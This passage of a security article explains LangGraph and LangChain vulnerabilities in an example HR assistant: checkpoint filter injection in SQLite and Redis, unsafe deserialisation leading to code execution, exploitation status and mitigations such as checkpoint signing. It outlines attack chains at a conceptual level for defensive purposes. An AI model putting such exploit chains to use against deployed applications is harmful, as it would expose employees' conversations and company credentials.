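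The data in step 4 is in MessagePack, a binary format that programs can extend with their own types. LangGraph had added an extension for rebuilding Python objects. Unlike LangChain's loader, which had a list of permitted classes, this extension accepted any function in any module that Python could import. It gave an attacker similar power to `pickle`, Python's own format, which LangGraph had already switched off by default.

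LangGraph's advisory for the second flaw, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), describes a much smaller risk. It rates the severity 6.8 because an attacker must first be able to change stored checkpoints, which usually means the company has already had a serious break-in. It also says the LangGraph team knew of no practical attack on existing deployments.

Porat's chain needs no such access, because step 2 puts the false checkpoint into the query's results without writing to the database. LangChain had fixed the SQLite flaw in December 2025, three months before the advisory, and Porat agrees that this fix breaks the chain. The advisory's assessment was therefore reasonable for applications with the fix, but it understated the risk for those that had not updated the SQLite component.

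### Affected and unaffected setups

The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, concerns checkpoints stored in Redis, a database that keeps its data mainly in memory. Porat describes it as the same kind of injection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) places the flaw in LangGraph's JavaScript package, where the component pasted both keys and values into queries written in RediSearch, not SQL. A server that fixed the keys and let Marta supply only a date would have been safe with SQLite but not with Redis.

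| Setup | Could a filter expose other people's conversations? | Could a filter run code? |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, users control the filter's keys | Yes, before `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 | Yes, if the checkpoint loader was also unpatched |
| Redis, users control the filter's keys or values | Yes, before `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 | Not demonstrated |
| SQLite or Redis, but only server code sets the filter | No | No |
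| PostgreSQL on the company's own server | Not through these flaws | Not through these flaws |
| LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's hosting service | No | No |

Check Point says in its summary for a general audience that the chain works with either SQLite or Redis, but Porat's technical account shows code execution only for SQLite. The loader flaw is in LangGraph's Python code and the Redis flaw is in its JavaScript code, so the two probably don't combine.

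Porat also found a smaller problem in both the SQLite and PostgreSQL components. LangGraph inserted whole numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into queries. Python doesn't enforce the declared type of an argument, so a caller could have passed text instead. LangChain changed these queries to use parameters.

Check Point also warns that LangGraph has no built-in login when a company hosts it. If the HR assistant's developers put its server on the company network without adding a login, anyone on that network could call the history function, even without an account in the assistant.

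The fixed version of the loader is easy to get wrong because sources differ. GitLab gives `langgraph` 1.0.10, and Porat's timeline gives `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1. These are different packages, and a developer should update both. The statement in OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* that "No known patch is public" is evidently out of date.

### What a stored conversation contains

In an HR assistant, reading the checkpoints could be worse than getting past the search filter. The application copies retrieved text into the conversation, and the copies don't keep the owner field. After Ines asks who can cover for Piotr, her saved conversation may include his lifting restriction, two CVs and the model's comparison of the applicants. A query that returns her checkpoints reveals all of this, even if every document filter works.

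The saved messages also contain tool results and any reasoning text that the developer left in the metadata. According to Kodem's *CVE-2026-27022*, the applications at risk from the Redis flaw are those that separate users only by conversation thread. The HR assistant is one of them because it files checkpoints by thread.

According to Check Point, an attacker who can run code also gets the keys for the model provider, customer records from connected systems and a way into the rest of the internal network. The attacker could also change how the assistant behaves for everybody. With the HR assistant, the attacker could send email from the HR department's address without having to trick the model.

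In March 2026, the security company Cyera publicised three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph. TechRadar's *Each vulnerability exposes a different class of enterprise data* quotes Cyera researcher Vladimir Tokarev, who names files, environment secrets and conversation history as the exposed data. CVE-2026-34070, which `langchain-core` 1.2.22 fixes, exposes the files. LangGrinch exposes the secrets, and the SQLite flaw exposes the conversations. LangChain had fixed those two in December 2025, so only CVE-2026-34070 was new for applications running current versions.

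### Three flaws in one loader

CVE-2026-28277 was neither the first nor the last flaw of its kind in LangGraph's checkpoint loader, JsonPlusSerializer:

| Identifier | Published | Format | Fixed in `langgraph-checkpoint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | November 2025 | JSON | 3.0 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | March 2026 | MessagePack | 4.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-48775 | June 2026 | JSON | 4.1.1 |

All three flaws could let attackers run code through stored data. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), the first is dangerous if an attacker can get the application to save hostile data in JSON mode. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), only attackers who can change checkpoints already in the database can exploit the last.

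OSV's full advisory for the June flaw, *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), helps explain why the problem returned. LangGraph had moved to MessagePack and no longer wrote checkpoints that needed the dangerous JSON feature, but the loader kept the feature to read old ones. Every checkpoint component that LangGraph supplies uses this loader by default, so applications were running code needed only for old checkpoints.

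Version 4.1.1 removes the feature. As a result, some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries instead of the objects the application needs. If Marta returned to a conversation from that period, the assistant might fail with an error, which is mild compared with code execution. The new version still builds objects with arguments from the stored data, so write access to the checkpoints remains sensitive.

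### Demonstrated exploits and reported attacks

Researchers have demonstrated that some of these flaws can be exploited. The LangGrinch advisory includes a short program that retrieves a secret, and Action1's *CVE-2025-68664* reports verified proof-of-concept code. Porat worked through the SQLite chain to the point where the server runs a command. Public accounts of the Redis flaw and CVE-2026-48775 describe each fault and its possible effects but include no comparable demonstration.

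Evidence of real attacks is a separate matter, and each statement about it has a date:

- A copy of CVEFeed's *LANGCHAIN CORE* from 18 March 2026 counts 19 public exploits or proofs of concept for four `langchain-core` flaws, including LangGrinch. It lists none of the four as actively exploited according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
- LangGraph's March 2026 advisory for CVE-2026-28277 reports "no evidence of exploitation in the wild".
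- CISA's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) gives exploitation as "none", but CISA made it on 27 May 2026, one day after publication.
- The advisory for CVE-2026-48775, which OSV published in its present form in July 2026, also reports no evidence of attacks.

Attackers have exploited Langflow, a visual builder for similar applications. It is a separate product with its own flaws, so those attacks aren't evidence that anyone has exploited the flaws described here.

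As with the vector-store flaws, the lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, since a single web request could be enough to send out a stolen password. Nineteen public exploits also make an outdated application easier to attack than it was in December 2025.

### Protecting saved conversations

The first step is to update. In Python, `langchain-core` 1.3.3 (or 0.3.85 in the older series) includes the fixes for LangGrinch and the broad allowlist. `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 includes those for the three loader flaws, and SQLite users also need version 3.0.1 of the SQLite component.

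The history page doesn't need all the options that `get_state_history()` offers. The server can take Marta's identity from her login, check that the requested thread belongs to her and choose the filter's keys itself. If she wants to search by date, her browser should send only the date, and the server should check it before using it.

A further safeguard is to sign each checkpoint. When the application saves the data *d* for checkpoint *c* in thread *h*, it computes a code with a secret key *K* and stores it alongside:

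*t* = MAC(*K*, (*h*, *c*, *d*))

Before loading the checkpoint, it recomputes the code and rejects the data if the two codes differ. Someone who can write to the database but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid code. The false row in Porat's chain would also fail the check, if the check runs before deserialisation. Including *h* stops an attacker from copying one of Ines's signed checkpoints into Marta's conversation.

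Signing would not have stopped LangGrinch, because the application itself saved the hostile dictionary and would have signed it. An attacker who used LangGrinch to read the environment might also have stolen *K*. Signing only establishes who saved the data, so the application still needs escaping and a narrow list of classes to load it safely.

The developer can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack. Check Point recommends a credential broker, a separate service that acts on the application's behalf or issues short-lived keys. The HR assistant's mail tool could call a small internal service that holds the mail password and accepts only the standard message types. The assistant's process would then have no mail password in its environment, although an attacker running code there could still use the service to send standard messages.

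Deleting old conversations helps too. If each of the 3,000 employees asks one question a week and each question leaves four checkpoints, the database gains 12,000 checkpoints a week, or about 624,000 a year. Deleting them after 30 days would keep the total at roughly 51,000. The company may have to keep some HR correspondence for longer, but it can store the final answers separately, without the retrieved files, tool results and reasoning.

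If the HR assistant ran an affected version with one of the exposed features, the company should update it and also replace every key and password that the server process could read. Any that an attacker copied before the update would otherwise still work.
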